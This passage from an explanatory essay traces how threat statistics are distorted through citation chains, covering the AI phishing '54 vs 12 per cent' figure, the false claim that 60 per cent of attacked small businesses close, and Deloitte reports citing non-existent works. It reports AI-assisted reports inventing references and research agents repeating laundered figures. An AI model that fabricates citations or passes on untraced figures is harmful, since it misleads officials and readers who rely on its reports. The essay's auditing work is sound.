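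Zhu and colleagues went beyond citation support by testing whether a report reached a false conclusion. They could test this only because they had chosen the falsehoods themselves, whereas nobody knows the true share of companies that receive AI-written phishing emails.

An audit of citation support can penalise an agent for being careful. Suppose a better agent adds that the two round-ups appear to repeat a single survey by a company that sells email filters. The warning is true and useful, but neither round-up contains it. A grader that compares each sentence with one cited page at a time would mark it as unsupported, so the warning would lower the report's score.

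## How can a statistic be traced back to its origin?

In a citation-chain audit, the auditor follows a figure from one citation to the next until reaching its origin or a dead end, and records what changed along the way. An audit of citation support goes only as far as the page that the report cites.

### The procedure

To establish what the figure means, the auditor first writes down its value, unit, population, period, definition and named source. In the Harrow Mail example, the agent wrote that "61% of companies have suffered AI-driven phishing attacks." The value is 61, the unit is per cent of companies, and the definition is having "suffered" an attack, a term the sentence leaves unexplained. The population and period are blank because the sentence doesn't identify the companies or the year. The auditor records these blanks too, since they often show where a caveat was dropped.

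The audit then goes as follows:

1. Open the first page that the report cites for the figure. Find the figure and copy the whole sentence, along with any note about the sample or method.
2. Compare the page's version with the report's and write down every difference, including differences that make the claim weaker.
3. If the page credits another source, open that source and compare again.
4. Stop at an origin or a dead end.
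5. Repeat this for the report's other citations for the same figure, then count the independent origins.

A dead end may be a page that lacks the figure, or one that states it without a source or data. Sometimes the auditor can't open the next page because it has been removed or is behind a paywall. Those cases should be counted separately, since the missing page may well be the origin. *Significance and implications of accurate and proper citations in clinical research studies* offers useful labels for the changes along the way, such as "fact not found" for a claim missing from the cited article and "secondary citation" for citing an article that itself relied on a citation.

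Deciding whether a page is the origin takes some judgement, because publishers often present other people's numbers as their own. An origin should show how somebody produced the figure, for example with a sample, a count or a calculation. If the page shows no method and cites no source, the auditor can search for earlier documents with the same values. This works better for an unusual pair of numbers than for a round number like 80 per cent. The record should describe a match found this way as only a probable origin. Dates help to rule out candidates published after the page.

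Counting origins also takes care, since two papers that analyse the same data count as only one.

### Summary measures

For a single figure, the record of changes is the result. A report with dozens of figures needs a summary. Suppose an auditor checks *N* figures, of which *N*ₒ reach an origin, and *N*ₐ of those differ from the origin in value, unit, population, period or definition. Then

share reaching an origin = *N*ₒ / *N*

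share altered on the way = *N*ₐ / *N*ₒ

The other measure is the number of steps, or links, between the report and the origin. A report that cites the origin directly is one step away.

For example, an auditor checks 20 figures. Twelve reach an origin, five reach a dead end, and three lead to pages that the auditor can't open. The share reaching an origin is 60 per cent, or as high as 75 per cent if all three unopened pages are origins. Eight of the 12 traced figures have changed, so the share altered is 67 per cent. Dividing by all 20 figures would give 40 per cent, but that would count every untraced figure as unaltered and make a poorly sourced report look more accurate.

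The number of steps matters because each retelling is another chance to lose something. If a writer preserves every detail 80 per cent of the time, a figure survives four retellings intact with a probability of 0.8⁴, or 41 per cent. (This assumes that writers make mistakes independently and that nobody goes back to the origin to repair them.)

### How a medical belief grew without new data

Scholars have carried out such audits on a much larger scale. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, Greenberg (2009) mapped the citations behind one claim about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. The claim was that patients' muscle fibres produce β amyloid, a protein known from Alzheimer's disease, and that the protein injures them. Greenberg found 242 papers that discussed the claim and 675 citations among them. He sorted the papers by whether they contained relevant data,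 and the citations by whether they supported the claim. A second investigator checked the information extracted from 17 per cent of the papers, including all those with data.

Ten papers contained the most important data. Four supported the belief, all from one laboratory, and two of those probably reported mostly the same data. The other six weakened or contradicted the belief. In three of these six, independent laboratories examined 35 patients. They found no affected fibres in 28 patients and at most five in each of the other seven, although a typical biopsy contains thousands of fibres. The four supportive papers received 94 per cent of the 214 citations to the ten papers.

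Greenberg gave names to several ways in which citations had strengthened the belief:

- *Citation bias* is the neglect of contrary evidence, as with the six papers above.
- *Amplification* is the growth of a belief through citations to papers that contain no data on it, such as reviews.
- *Citation diversion* is citing a paper for something other than what it found. Three papers cited one study as confirmation, although it had found none of the protein in three of five patients and only a "few fibres" with it in the other two.
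- *Citation transmutation* is the conversion of a hypothesis into a fact. One paper had proposed that deposits of the protein "may represent early changes", and a later paper cited it for the statement that the deposits come before other damage.

For that last claim, about the order of events, nine of 37 citations led to papers that did not discuss the order at all.

Greenberg measured amplification by counting citation paths, the routes a reader could take through the literature by following references. If paper A cites B and B cites C, there are three paths: A to B, B to C, and A to B to C. The number grows very quickly as papers accumulate. The 636 supportive citations formed 220,553 paths, and 63 per cent of them ran through a single review article. One early citation can belong to thousands of later paths, so this figure is not the share of authors who relied on the review. The three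 "confirming" citations alone had led to 7,848 paths within ten years.

Greenberg studied only one belief, so his percentages don't apply to medicine in general, let alone to cybersecurity. An auditor who starts from a report and follows its citations would probably miss the six critical papers, which received only 6 per cent of the 214 citations. Greenberg found them by searching for everything written on the question. For an important figure, an auditor should therefore also search for other measurements of the same thing.

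Puy, Linga and colleagues (2025), in *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support*, applied Greenberg's approach to the claims that irrigation produces 40 per cent of the world's crops and accounts for 70 per cent of freshwater withdrawals. They collected 3,693 documents that made these claims or were cited for them. Only about 1.5 per cent of the documents cited for the numbers contained original data. About 80 per cent of the citation paths for the crop figure, and 60 per cent of those for the water figure, ended at a page without data or without the number. Another 11 per cent ended at documents that the researchers could not open, which they reported separately.

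The changes introduced as writers cited these figures resemble those in threat reports. One author turned "40–45%" into "40%", and another reported a share of calories as a share of food production. Several confused water withdrawals with water consumption, although much of the water farmers withdraw flows back into rivers. The earliest source that Puy and colleagues found for the crop figure was a forecast about grain in the year 2000.

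According to Puy and colleagues, the claim became more certain along 9 per cent of paths and less certain along about 8 per cent. They summarise this as "roughly one in seven" paths altering the claim's strength, but the two figures add up to about 17 per cent, which is closer to one in six, unless some paths are counted in both.

Puy and colleagues also recalculated both statistics from the available data and got 18 to 50 per cent for irrigated grain and 45 to 90 per cent for water. The traditional figures lie within those ranges, so they may be right, but the data don't justify such precision.

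### 54 per cent against 12 per cent

One of the most repeated statistics about AI and crime is that AI phishing succeeds 54 per cent of the time and ordinary phishing 12 per cent. KnowBe4, which sells anti-phishing training, cites it in a post titled *AI-Powered Phishing Fuels Ransomware Losses* (2025) and credits it to researchers at Resilience, a cyber insurance and risk company.

The sentence that KnowBe4 quotes is easy to trace to Resilience's *New insights on the evolving threat landscape* (2025), and KnowBe4 copied it correctly. An audit that checked only whether the cited source supports the claim would stop there and pass it. But Resilience gives no source for the figure. The figure appears under "Key findings from our analysis", on a page that describes the underlying report as an analysis of insurance claims and threat intelligence, so a reader would naturally assume that Resilience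 had calculated the success rates from its clients' losses. Insurance claims can hardly produce such rates, because companies claim for attacks that worked, and an insurer does not learn how many phishing emails their staff ignored.

Other figures in the same post show why an auditor should record periods and definitions. Resilience writes that ransomware attacks are "hitting 17% harder", but also that the average ransomware claim rose from $705,000 in 2024 to $1.18 million in 2025, a rise of 67 per cent. The two comparisons may use different periods, since Claims Journal (2025) describes the 17 per cent as a year-on-year rise for the first half of 2025. Resilience also attributes 88 per cent of "material losses" to social engineering, while Claims Journal, citing the company's report, gives the share as 60 per cent of "incurred losses". These may be different measures, but the post doesn't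 define either.

Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report 2025* (Microsoft, 2025) includes the same pair of numbers. Its reference list leads to a likely origin, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024). Spear phishing is phishing tailored to a particular person. The paper, three of whose five authors were at the Harvard Kennedy School, reports click rates of 54 per cent for AI-written emails and 12 per cent for a control group.

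Resilience and Microsoft most likely each took the figure from the Harvard experiment. Resilience can't have taken it from Microsoft's published report, because that report appeared in October 2025 and KnowBe4's post, which repeats Resilience's figure, appeared on 12 September. Resilience's post does not confirm that the figure came from the experiment, but the numbers match, and Business Insurance's *Data theft leading cyber threat in 2025* describes a later Resilience report that credits a Harvard study with finding AI phishing more than four times as effective as traditional methods.

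Both companies' pages very probably report the same experiment. A research agent that found both might treat them as strong corroboration, as if an insurer's claims data agreed with the records of one of the world's largest email providers.

### What the retellings changed

Microsoft's version spread furthest. The Register covered it, and other outlets then drew on The Register's report. SC Media's *Higher phishing success, profitability seen with AI emails* cites The Register for the numbers. In *People are falling for AI phishing attempts 4.5x more often*, PC Gamer quotes Microsoft's own sentence but found it through The Register. Paubox's *Microsoft*, by a company that sells secure email, credits Microsoft with measuring the rates. The Ukrainian news site 112.ua took the story in *AI Phishing Rises by 450%* from another site, Korrespondent.net.

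| Page | What it compares AI phishing with | Whom it credits | Steps to the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resilience | "Traditional attempts" | Its own analysis | 1 (probable) |
| KnowBe4 | "Traditional attempts" | Resilience | 2 (probable) |
| Microsoft | "Standard attempts" | Heiding and colleagues, in the reference list | 1 |
| PC Gamer | "Human ones", in the headline | Microsoft, via The Register | 2 |
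| Paubox | Emails "written manually" | Microsoft | 2 |
| SC Media | "Conventional" attempts | The Register | 3 |
| 112.ua | "Regular" messages | Korrespondent.net | 4, if that site used The Register |

PC Gamer and Paubox made the most serious change by turning a comparison between AI emails and "standard" ones into a comparison between AI and people. The experiment also included emails by human experts, and 54 per cent of recipients clicked on those as well.

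The arithmetic also changed. Since 54 is 4.5 times 12, the increase is 350 per cent, as Heiding and colleagues correctly state. Microsoft calls it "a 4.5× increase" in a summary sheet that names no study beside the number, and 112.ua reports in its headline that phishing itself rose by 450 per cent. A real increase of 450 per cent would take a click rate from 12 to 66 per cent. The 112.ua article also presents The Register as a source for Microsoft's report, which reverses the chain, so an agent that trusted the article would look for the origin in the wrong direction.

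### Three clicks

Heiding and colleagues recruited 101 people through flyers and mailing lists at universities, offering each a $5 gift card or donation. The participants stated their affiliation and field of work, and expected to receive targeted marketing emails. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups and sent each person one email. They reported the results as percentages, but only one set of whole numbers matches those percentages for 101 people in groups of about 25.

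| Group | Email | Clicked the link |
|---|---|---|
| Control | One generic invitation to a paid workshop | 3 of 26 (11.5%) |
| Human expert | One invitation to join research projects | 13 of 24 (54.2%) |
| AI alone | A separate email for each person, based on an AI-compiled profile | 14 of 26 (53.8%) |
| AI with human help | The same, with corrections where needed | 14 of 25 (56.0%) |

The figure presented as the worldwide success rate of "traditional" phishing thus comes from three people who clicked on a workshop invitation. If two more had clicked, the AI emails would have been 2.8 times as successful as the control email instead of 4.7 times. (The usual 4.5 comes from dividing the rounded percentages.) The difference is still too large to put down to chance. The paper gives a standard error of 11.8 percentage points for the 42-point gap, so a 95 per cent confidence interval runs from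 about 19 to 65 points. AI did better than the control email, but "4.5 times" is too uncertain to repeat as a fixed ratio.

The control email is a poor stand-in for ordinary phishing. The paper's introduction describes the control messages as scam emails from online databases, but according to the methods section, Heiding and colleagues started with spam from their own inboxes, found that many email programs blocked it, and toned it down until it got through. The resulting email, printed in the appendix, opens with a grammatical mistake and advertises an eight-week research workshop for $320. The expert email and the paper's sample AI email offered research work or a collaboration instead of asking for money. The workshop also starts on 1 February 2024, while the deadlines in those other emails fall in November 2024. Unless that date is a misprint, the control group received an invitation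 to a workshop that had ended months earlier.

Some flaws may make the difference look too small. Filters often block ordinary spam, so a message that gets through may do better than most real phishing. Only 60 of the 101 participants clicked or claimed their reward within a week, and some of the others may never have read their email, which would make all the click rates too low.

The AI emails differed from the control email in who wrote them, how personal they were and what they offered, so the 54 against 12 comparison can't show how much each difference contributed. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) treats it as established that personalised phishing generally beats untargeted phishing, and therefore compares AI-written spear phishing with real spear-phishing emails. That comparison is fairer, but the study measures how suspicious people find the emails, not whether they click.

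In Heiding and colleagues' experiment, the human expert group is the closest to a fair comparison with AI, and it suggests that AI matched people. But in 11 of the 24 expert emails, a formatting error extended the link over the rest of the message, which may have increased clicks. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with five of the 13 (38 per cent) who received the email as intended. On the other hand, the experts wrote one email for the whole group, while the AI wrote a new one for each person, which may have favoured the AI. With so few people, the experiment can't settle whether AI or human experts write better phishing emails.

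Heiding and colleagues also counted a click on a link as a "success". They did not test whether anyone would then have entered a password or paid money, and they list that as a question for future work. Resilience places its "success rate" beside a figure for losses, which suggests that 54 per cent of AI phishing attacks end in a loss.

An accurate sentence for a threat report would be only a little longer than the popular one, such as "In a 2024 experiment with university volunteers, 14 of 26 people clicked a link in an AI-personalised email, compared with 13 of 24 for an email by human experts and 3 of 26 for a generic one." A hospital group could still learn from it, but would be unlikely to base a budget on it.

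Resilience's later wording is more careful. Claims Journal (2026) reports that phishing rose from 21 per cent of the company's incurred losses in 2024 to 50 per cent in 2025. It adds that AI may explain the increase, although attributing any particular attack to AI is difficult.

### The profit figure that travelled with it

Several retellings include a second claim, that AI can make phishing up to 50 times more profitable. Microsoft's reference list correctly attributes this to Heiding and colleagues and adds that it applies to large groups. The audit shouldn't stop there, because this number is the output of a model. For each email, the expected revenue is

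chance of a click × chance that a click leads to a payment × size of the payment.

Only the first term comes from the experiment. Heiding and colleagues found no credible estimate of the second, so they used rates of 0.6, 2.35 and 7.9 per cent from ordinary marketing. For the third they used $136, with a footnote to an IT company's web page of phishing statistics. They state that they assume this estimate is unbiased. The chain that began with Microsoft therefore leads to a statistics page, the kind of source an auditor is trying to trace past.

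The results depend heavily on those inputs. Human experts lose money in five of the six scenarios in the table of hourly profits, so those scenarios give no meaningful ratio. In the sixth, which combines the highest payment rate with Russian wages, they earn $6.10 an hour, compared with $338.60 for fully automated AI, a ratio of about 55. "Up to 50 times" therefore describes the result under the most favourable assumptions, and "50 times" without "up to" would be wrong.

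The strongest evidence that AI gives criminals an advantage is the labour it saves. Heiding and colleagues needed about 34 minutes to research one person and write an email by hand, while the automated system did the same work for about four cents. Even if AI emails are no more persuasive than an expert's, criminals can send far more of them. Though less striking, that is a better reason for concern than the 12 per cent figure.

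### Figures in AI-assisted research notes

Everything in that chain could have happened without AI. In March 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, published research notes that are closer to the reports AI research agents write. The notes state that they were "generated with AI assistance" and lack official review, which is more than most publishers disclose. Most of the figures in the notes name a source, so an auditor can start there. Three of the figures need different checks.

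The first is an 89 per cent rise in AI-enabled attacks, which comes from the security company CrowdStrike. An auditor needs to know what CrowdStrike counted. "AI-enabled attacks" might mean attacks in which AI did some of the work, or all attacks by groups known to use AI. Confusing the two undermined the 80 per cent ransomware paper. The auditor also needs the base, since a rise from 100 attacks to 189 and one from 10,000 to 18,900 are both 89 per cent. Without both the definition and the base, the figure can't support a claim about how common such attacks are, even if it is correctly attributed to CrowdStrike.

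Tracing the figure of 4,000 compromised developer machines requires checking what the original source counted, because software registries count downloads, not machines. One developer may download a package twice, and automated build systems and security scanners also download packages. If the 4,000 began as a download count, the number of compromised machines could be much lower. The wording "compromised developer machines" is supported only if the original source counted infected machines.

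The third figure is that 19.7 per cent of the software packages AI models recommended did not exist. This matters because a criminal can register an invented name and fill the package with malware. The figure comes from *We Have a Package for You!*, a paper by Joseph Spracklen, Raveen Wijewickrama, A H M Nazmus Sakib, Anindya Maiti, Bimal Viswanath and Murtuza Jadliwala. An auditor should compare any author credit with that list, because a wrong name suggests that the report's writer never opened the paper.

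Spracklen and his co-authors had 16 models write code and found 440,445 invented packages among 2.23 million recommendations, which does give 19.7 per cent. But the average was about 5 per cent for commercial models and nearly 22 per cent for open ones, so the overall figure depends on how many of each they tested. Companies have also long since replaced these models. A team that uses a current commercial model shouldn't expect one recommendation in five to be invented.

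These three figures were chosen because they looked worth checking, so they can't show how reliable the notes are as a whole, and questions remain about two of them. AI-assisted notes also aren't always exaggerated. In its note of 31 August 2026, the Alliance uses 405 samples from Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, to argue that claims about AI malware are overblown.

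## Have false threat statistics shaped policy?

Perhaps the best-documented false statistic in cybersecurity policy is the claim that 60 per cent of small businesses close within six months of a cyberattack. US officials repeated it to Congress, and lawmakers wrote it into two bills. Nextgov, a news site that covers federal technology, looked for the source and reported in *How a Fake Cyber Statistic Raced Through Washington* (2017) that the claim was not based on any study.

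### From a blog post to an infographic

The earliest use of the 60 per cent figure that Nextgov found is in a September 2011 Business Insider article by Ramon Ray, who worked for a small-business media company. Ray began with a figure from the security company Symantec on the share of targeted attacks aimed at smaller firms, and ended with the 60 per cent figure, for which he gave no source. A month later the National Cyber Security Alliance, a US non-profit that promotes online safety, issued a press release about one of its surveys and linked to Ray's article as background. The Alliance later used the figure in an infographic, crediting it to Symantec without linking to a study.

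When Nextgov asked about the figure in March 2017, Alliance staff thought it came from a 2012 study that Symantec had sponsored. Symantec replied that the figure was not from its research and pointed to Ray's article. Ray believed that a security expert had supplied it in an interview, but could not remember the expert's name. A citation-chain audit would record this as a dead end, leaving open whether the expert had data or was guessing.

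The National Cyber Security Alliance removed the infographic. It said in a statement that the figure did not come from its research, that it cannot verify the original source, and that people should stop using the figure.

### How officials used it

By then the figure had been in official use for at least two years. Aguilar (2015), in *The Need for Greater Focus on the Cybersecurity Challenges*, put the share at half rather than 60 per cent. Aguilar was a commissioner of the SEC, which regulates US financial markets. His footnote cites testimony that Jane LeClair of the National Cybersecurity Institute gave to the House Small Business Committee in April 2015. In it, he acknowledges that LeClair gave no source and suggests that the number came from a 2012 "study" by the Alliance, but the document he cites for that study is the infographic.

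Another witness, the consultant Angela Dingle, gave the same committee the 60 per cent figure, according to FedScoop's *Small business cybersecurity lagging as attacks increase*. A speaker in a 2017 U.S. House of Representatives hearing transcript states the figure, then repeats "Sixty percent" for emphasis.

In March 2017, Maureen Ohlhausen of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and Charles Romine of NIST both cited the statistic in testimony. Ohlhausen's source was a *Denver Post* article that credited the Alliance. The statistic had passed from the forgotten expert to Ray's article, probably from there to the infographic, and then through the newspaper to her testimony.

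The two bills would have required NIST to publish cybersecurity guidance for small businesses. The Senate version listed the figure among its "findings", the opening statements that explain why a law is needed. The House Science Committee (2017) gave the figure without a source in a press release announcing the House version. When the committee met to approve the bill, its chairman used a stronger wording, which he attributed to the Alliance (Smith, 2017, *Statement of Chairman Lamar Smith*).

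| Document | What happens to small businesses after an attack | Source given |
|---|---|---|
| Aguilar, October 2015 | Half "go out of business within six months" | Unsourced testimony and a supposed study |
| Senate bill, April 2017 | 60% "are out of business within 6 months" | The Alliance |
| House Science Committee, April 2017 | 60% "are out of business within six months" | None |
| Smith, 2 May 2017 | 60% "go bankrupt six months after" | The Alliance |

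Smith's version is a different claim because bankruptcy is a legal procedure for dealing with debts. Many businesses close without it, and some go through it and stay open. The other half of the sentence was also unclear. Peter Singer, a researcher at the think tank New America, told Nextgov that "suffering" a "cyberattack" could cover anything from a Russian influence operation to a burst of messages from a hacked Twitter account.

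Congress has some excuse for repeating the figure. Daniel Schuman, a former congressional staffer, told Nextgov that shrinking staffs had left members more dependent on what others told them. He was more critical of the FTC and NIST, which have the resources to trace a claim before testifying. Better data were also scarce. The Bureau of Justice Statistics, the agency most likely to collect them, had last published a study of cybercrime against businesses in 2005.

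NIST promised to remove the figure from its documents. The FTC treated the problem as one of permission, answering that it had relied on "respected sources" and would stop using the information if they wanted it to. Nextgov's *A Fake Cyber Stat Lives On in Congress* (2017) reports that the chairman of the House Small Business Committee cited the figure again at a hearing on cyber insurance in July, two months after the investigation appeared.

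Even sceptical coverage could spread doubtful numbers. PYMNTS's *Analysts Challenge US House Data On SME Cybersecurity* (2017) warned readers about the 60 per cent figure, but the same list of statistics included, without any warning, a claim that 80 per cent of British small firms hit by cyberattacks don't survive two years.

### Thirty-five closures in 25 years

Nextgov established that nobody could support the figure, but not that it was wrong. The best evidence against it comes from the security researcher Adrian Sanabria, who has spent nearly a decade looking for businesses that a security incident destroyed. In *Myths and Lies in InfoSec* (2023), Sanabria told a conference that the 60 per cent figure had "no basis in reality". In August 2026 he presented his list of these businesses at BSides Las Vegas, a hacker conference. According to MSP Success' *The phony 60% cyberattack statistic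 refuses to die* (2026), it contains 35 businesses over 25 years that appear to have closed primarily because of an incident.

Rankiteo's *Knights of Old* (2026), which seems to be a machine-written summary of the talk, describes how Sanabria compared the list with the claim. The telecoms company Verizon counted 7,152 confirmed breaches at small and medium-sized businesses in the year to October 2025. If 60 per cent of the victims had closed, there would have been

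0.6 × 7,152 ≈ 4,291 closures

in that year alone. Sanabria found an average of 1.4 a year. For both numbers to be right, he would have had to miss about 3,000 closures for each one he found, and somebody other than Sanabria would surely have noticed thousands of firms disappearing every year.

But the list can't establish the true rate, because it includes only closures that became public, and a three-person shop that shuts after losing its files may never explain why. If 1 per cent of the businesses in Verizon's count had closed, there would have been about 72 closures in a year, and a researcher working from news reports and court records could plausibly have missed most of them. Verizon's count also includes only breaches that it and its partners learned about. So the list is strong evidence against a rate of 60 per cent, but only weak evidence for any particular low rate.

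Deciding that a business closed "primarily" because of an incident also takes judgement. Knights of Old, a 150-year-old British haulage firm with about 750 employees, shut down in 2023 after a ransomware attack. The firm already had money troubles, and according to Rankiteo, its cyber insurance paid out eight months too late. It may have recovered if the attack hadn't happened, or it may have closed later anyway.

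A proper estimate would need a comparison group. Roughly one in ten US businesses closes in any given year, so perhaps 5 per cent of attacked businesses would close within six months even if the attacks did them no harm. The useful quantity is

closures due to attacks = closure rate of attacked businesses − closure rate of similar businesses not attacked.

No published study seems to have measured how often small American firms close after a cyberattack. MSP Success describes an informal check in which colleagues who had helped dozens of businesses recover could not name one that closed. But people who work in recovery mostly meet owners who are trying to stay open, so the article is right to treat the answers only as a reason to investigate.

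Below its summary, Rankiteo's page also has a structured record that lists the talk as a ransomware incident dated August 2026, with a severity of 100. The attack on Knights of Old happened three years earlier. A research agent that collected such records could count a lecture debunking a statistic as a new attack.

### Still in use

The disavowal has had little effect outside government. *The Hidden Cost of Neglect* (Stradling, 2025), an incident responder's article on the business directory Clutch, gives the 60 per cent figure three times without a source, though it gives a sample size for a Verizon statistic. In 2026 MSP Success still found the claim in newly published reports and on the home pages and sales pages of managed service providers (MSPs), companies that run other firms' computer systems. One industry body removed it from a video after a complaint.

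Solutions Review credits the figure to a different source, "a new study" by Switchfast Technologies, an IT company. Anyone who traced the number to that page could conclude that Switchfast had confirmed the Alliance's finding, but the Alliance has no such finding.

### AI figures in official use

A false statistic about business closures led at least one organisation to collect its own data. An executive at the Identity Theft Resource Center, a US non-profit that helps victims, had posted a senator's claim that half of small businesses fail within six months of a breach. The claim turned out to be untrue, and Identity Theft Resource Center's *The Weekly Breach Breakdown* (2021) says this prompted the centre to run its own survey of what happens to breached companies.

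The report on the centre's 2025 survey lists AI-powered attacks as a root cause in more than 41 per cent of incidents, a figure that is now widely quoted. The full headline of CPA Practice Advisor's *4 in 5 Small Businesses Had Cyberattacks Last Year* describes "almost half" as AI powered. KnowBe4's *81% of Small Businesses Sustained a Cyber Incident Over the Past Year* (2025) keeps the 41 per cent but applies it to AI-assisted social engineering, and to victims instead of incidents. The share of victims can differ from the share of incidents. If one company suffers three AI-powered breaches and another suffers one ordinary breach, AI was a cause in 75 per cent of incidents but for only 50 per cent of victims.

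The original wording has the same weakness as the survey of ransomware victims' beliefs, because it reports what businesses *cited* as a cause. An official looking for a figure on AI attacks on small firms would easily find all three versions.

Officials use such numbers. In April 2025 Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said in a speech that deepfake attacks had increased twentyfold in three years. A deepfake is an AI-made imitation of a real person's face or voice. The figure probably came from Signicat, a Norwegian company that sells identity checks, which had announced two months earlier that deepfake fraud attempts had risen 2,137 per cent over three years. A rise of that size multiplies the number of attempts by about 22, so "twentyfold" is a fair rounding.

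Signicat also put deepfakes at 6.5 per cent of fraud attempts. If the growth rate refers to that share, the starting point was

6.5% / 22.4 ≈ 0.3%.

A twentyfold rise and a rise from 0.3 to 6.5 per cent could be the same measurement, but the first sounds like an emergency and the second like a growing problem. Part of the growth may reflect better detection, since a company can only count the deepfakes it recognises. A bank therefore can't use the number to decide how much of its fraud budget to spend on deepfakes, though this doesn't make Barr's warning to banks wrong.

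AI figures don't yet seem to be as easy to trace through Congress as the 60 per cent figure, but legislators still introduce bills with unexplained numbers. In May 2026 the House Small Business Committee voted 23–0 for a bill on cybersecurity help for small firms. A press release from the Office of Rep. Rob Bresnahan (2026) quotes him as saying that small businesses are "210% more likely" than larger companies to experience cyber incidents. In the quotation, he doesn't give a source or explain whether the comparison is per company, per employee or per computer.

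According to Ripon Advance's *Bresnahan's bill to study cybersecurity help for small businesses passes committee* (2026), the bill would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, evaluate the help that small businesses already get. This is quite a sensible use of the claim, because a weak number is a reasonable basis for commissioning an evaluation, even though it is a poor reason to spend money.

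### Invented references are a different fault

Since 2025, several official reports have cited works that don't exist. The best-known is Deloitte Australia's review of a system that automates penalties for jobseekers, which it wrote for the country's employment department for about A$440,000. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, found that the review cited non-existent papers and attributed a passage to a court judgment that didn't contain it. In October 2025, Deloitte issued a corrected version that disclosed the use of an OpenAI model. It also agreed to refund part of the fee. The department maintained that the review's substance and recommendations had not changed.

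Deloitte's Canadian firm had a similar problem with a health workforce plan that cost Newfoundland and Labrador almost C$1.6 million. The firm acknowledged using AI for a small number of citations and stood by its recommendations. In the United States, the news site NOTUS found that the government's May 2025 "Make America Healthy Again" report on children's health cited seven studies that did not exist. Some of the report's web addresses contained traces of ChatGPT, though the White House attributed the errors to formatting. Of the known cases, ENISA's faulty footnotes are the closest to threat intelligence.

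A program that checked whether every cited work existed would have caught Deloitte's errors but passed the FTC's testimony. The testimony cited a real newspaper article for the 60 per cent figure, and that article credited a real organisation.

Laundering a claim can also hide an invented reference. If a government report cites a paper that doesn't exist, and a later writer repeats the claim but cites only the report, a reader who checks only that citation will find a genuine report and nothing wrong.

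The official reactions are also alike in that Deloitte's clients kept the recommendations after some of the references were removed, and MIT Sloan kept its advice on ransomware after dropping the 80 per cent figure. Either the conclusions had enough other support, or they had never depended much on the evidence.

### Did the 60 per cent figure change the law?

The fate of the two bills is a rare test of the figure's influence, because Congress removed the figure before it voted. On 28 September 2017 the Senate agreed to an amendment from Brian Schatz, the bill's sponsor. The Congressional Record (2017) gives the amendment's purpose as "To improve the bill" and shows that its only change was to strike the sentence beginning with "Sixty". The Senate then passed the bill by unanimous consent.

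Two weeks later the House passed its own version, which no longer had any findings. The debate in the Congressional Record's *NIST Small Business Cybersecurity Act* (2017) does not mention the 60 per cent figure. Daniel Webster, the bill's sponsor, still told the House that the bill described "the devastating impact of cyber attacks on a majority of small businesses". The bill no longer contained any such description, and "a majority" seems to be left over from the deleted figure.

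Other numbers replaced it. Smith, who had earlier used the bankruptcy version, now told the House that attacks on businesses with fewer than 250 employees had "grown from 18 percent in 2011 to 43 percent in 2015". These Symantec figures are the share of spear-phishing attacks aimed at businesses of that size, so they don't show how likely a small business is to be attacked. The share could rise while the number of attacks on small businesses fell.

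In July 2018 the House replaced the text of the Senate bill with its own, according to the Congressional Record's *MAIN STREET Cybersecurity Act of 2017* (2018). The result, the *NIST Small Business Cybersecurity Act* (2018), became law that August. It required NIST to publish voluntary guidance within a year and pay for it from existing funds.

There is no sign that anybody hesitated when the figure disappeared, which suggests that it was not decisive. A House committee staffer had told Nextgov in May that it was not "hugely important" to the bill. The main recorded objection was about money. Nextgov's *House Panel Passes Bill Requiring Federal Cyber Guidance for Small Businesses* (2017) reports that Eddie Bernice Johnson, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the bill gave NIST more work without more funding.

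The bill also had better arguments behind it. A national commission had recommended more help for small businesses in December 2016. Most small firms have no IT department, and Webster's family business had survived a ransomware attack because it had made a backup a few days earlier. NIST had been publishing guidance for small businesses since 2009, so the law mostly required the agency to continue that work. Free, voluntary guidance would be worth having even if attacks closed only one business in a hundred, or none at all.

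However, this test covers only the last stage. Committees in both chambers approved the bills while the figure was still in circulation, and members could still remember it after the sentence was struck. The 60 per cent figure may also have helped to get the subject onto a crowded agenda. It most likely had no effect on the final votes and an unknown, probably small, effect on what came up for a vote.

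It could matter more where a policy's value depends directly on the number. Aguilar's article suggested tax credits for security vendors and having the government act as a reinsurer for cyber insurance, and it pointed to British vouchers worth up to £5,000 for small firms. A rough measure of what such a programme achieves is

closures prevented = attacks prevented × share of attacks that lead to closure.

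Suppose a programme costs $30 million and prevents 1,000 attacks. If 60 per cent of attacks forced the victim to close, the programme would save 600 businesses, at $50,000 each. If the true share were 0.5 per cent, it would save five, at $6 million each. The programme might still be worthwhile because it would spare the other victims the cost of recovery, but officials would have to defend it on those grounds and might prefer to spend the money on something else.

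To show that a false figure affected a budget, a researcher would look for it in a calculation, such as a cost-benefit analysis or an agency's request for funds, and then redo the calculation with a defensible value. If the decision changes, the figure probably mattered. Drafts and internal emails can show whether officials had the number before they chose a policy or looked for it afterwards. The 2017 bills offer little budget evidence to examine, since the law provided no new money. A researcher could still check whether the time NIST staff spent on work for small businesses displaced other work.

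If several agencies relied on a figure and only some of them learned that its publisher had retracted it, researchers could also compare the two groups' spending before and after the retraction. An experiment could isolate the figure's effect more clearly. Researchers would give officials briefings that differed only in whether they contained the false figure, an accurate one or none, then ask them to divide a fixed budget among several threats. This would measure the effect on individual judgement, but real budgets also depend on negotiation, party politics and what the agency spent last year.

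## Can laundered figures enter the training of later models?

Language models learn from text on the web, so a figure laundered by one research agent could reach later models. The agent's report would go online, a crawler would collect it for a training set, and a new model would learn the figure and repeat it. No published study seems to have traced a threat statistic through all four steps, but researchers have tested the steps separately.

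The new model could repeat the figure from a web search or from memory. If it searches, it may find the old pages regardless of its training, but the training could make it more likely to treat them as reliable. If it answers from memory, the figure comes without a citation, so an auditor has no page from which to start tracing it.

### From an agent's report to a training set

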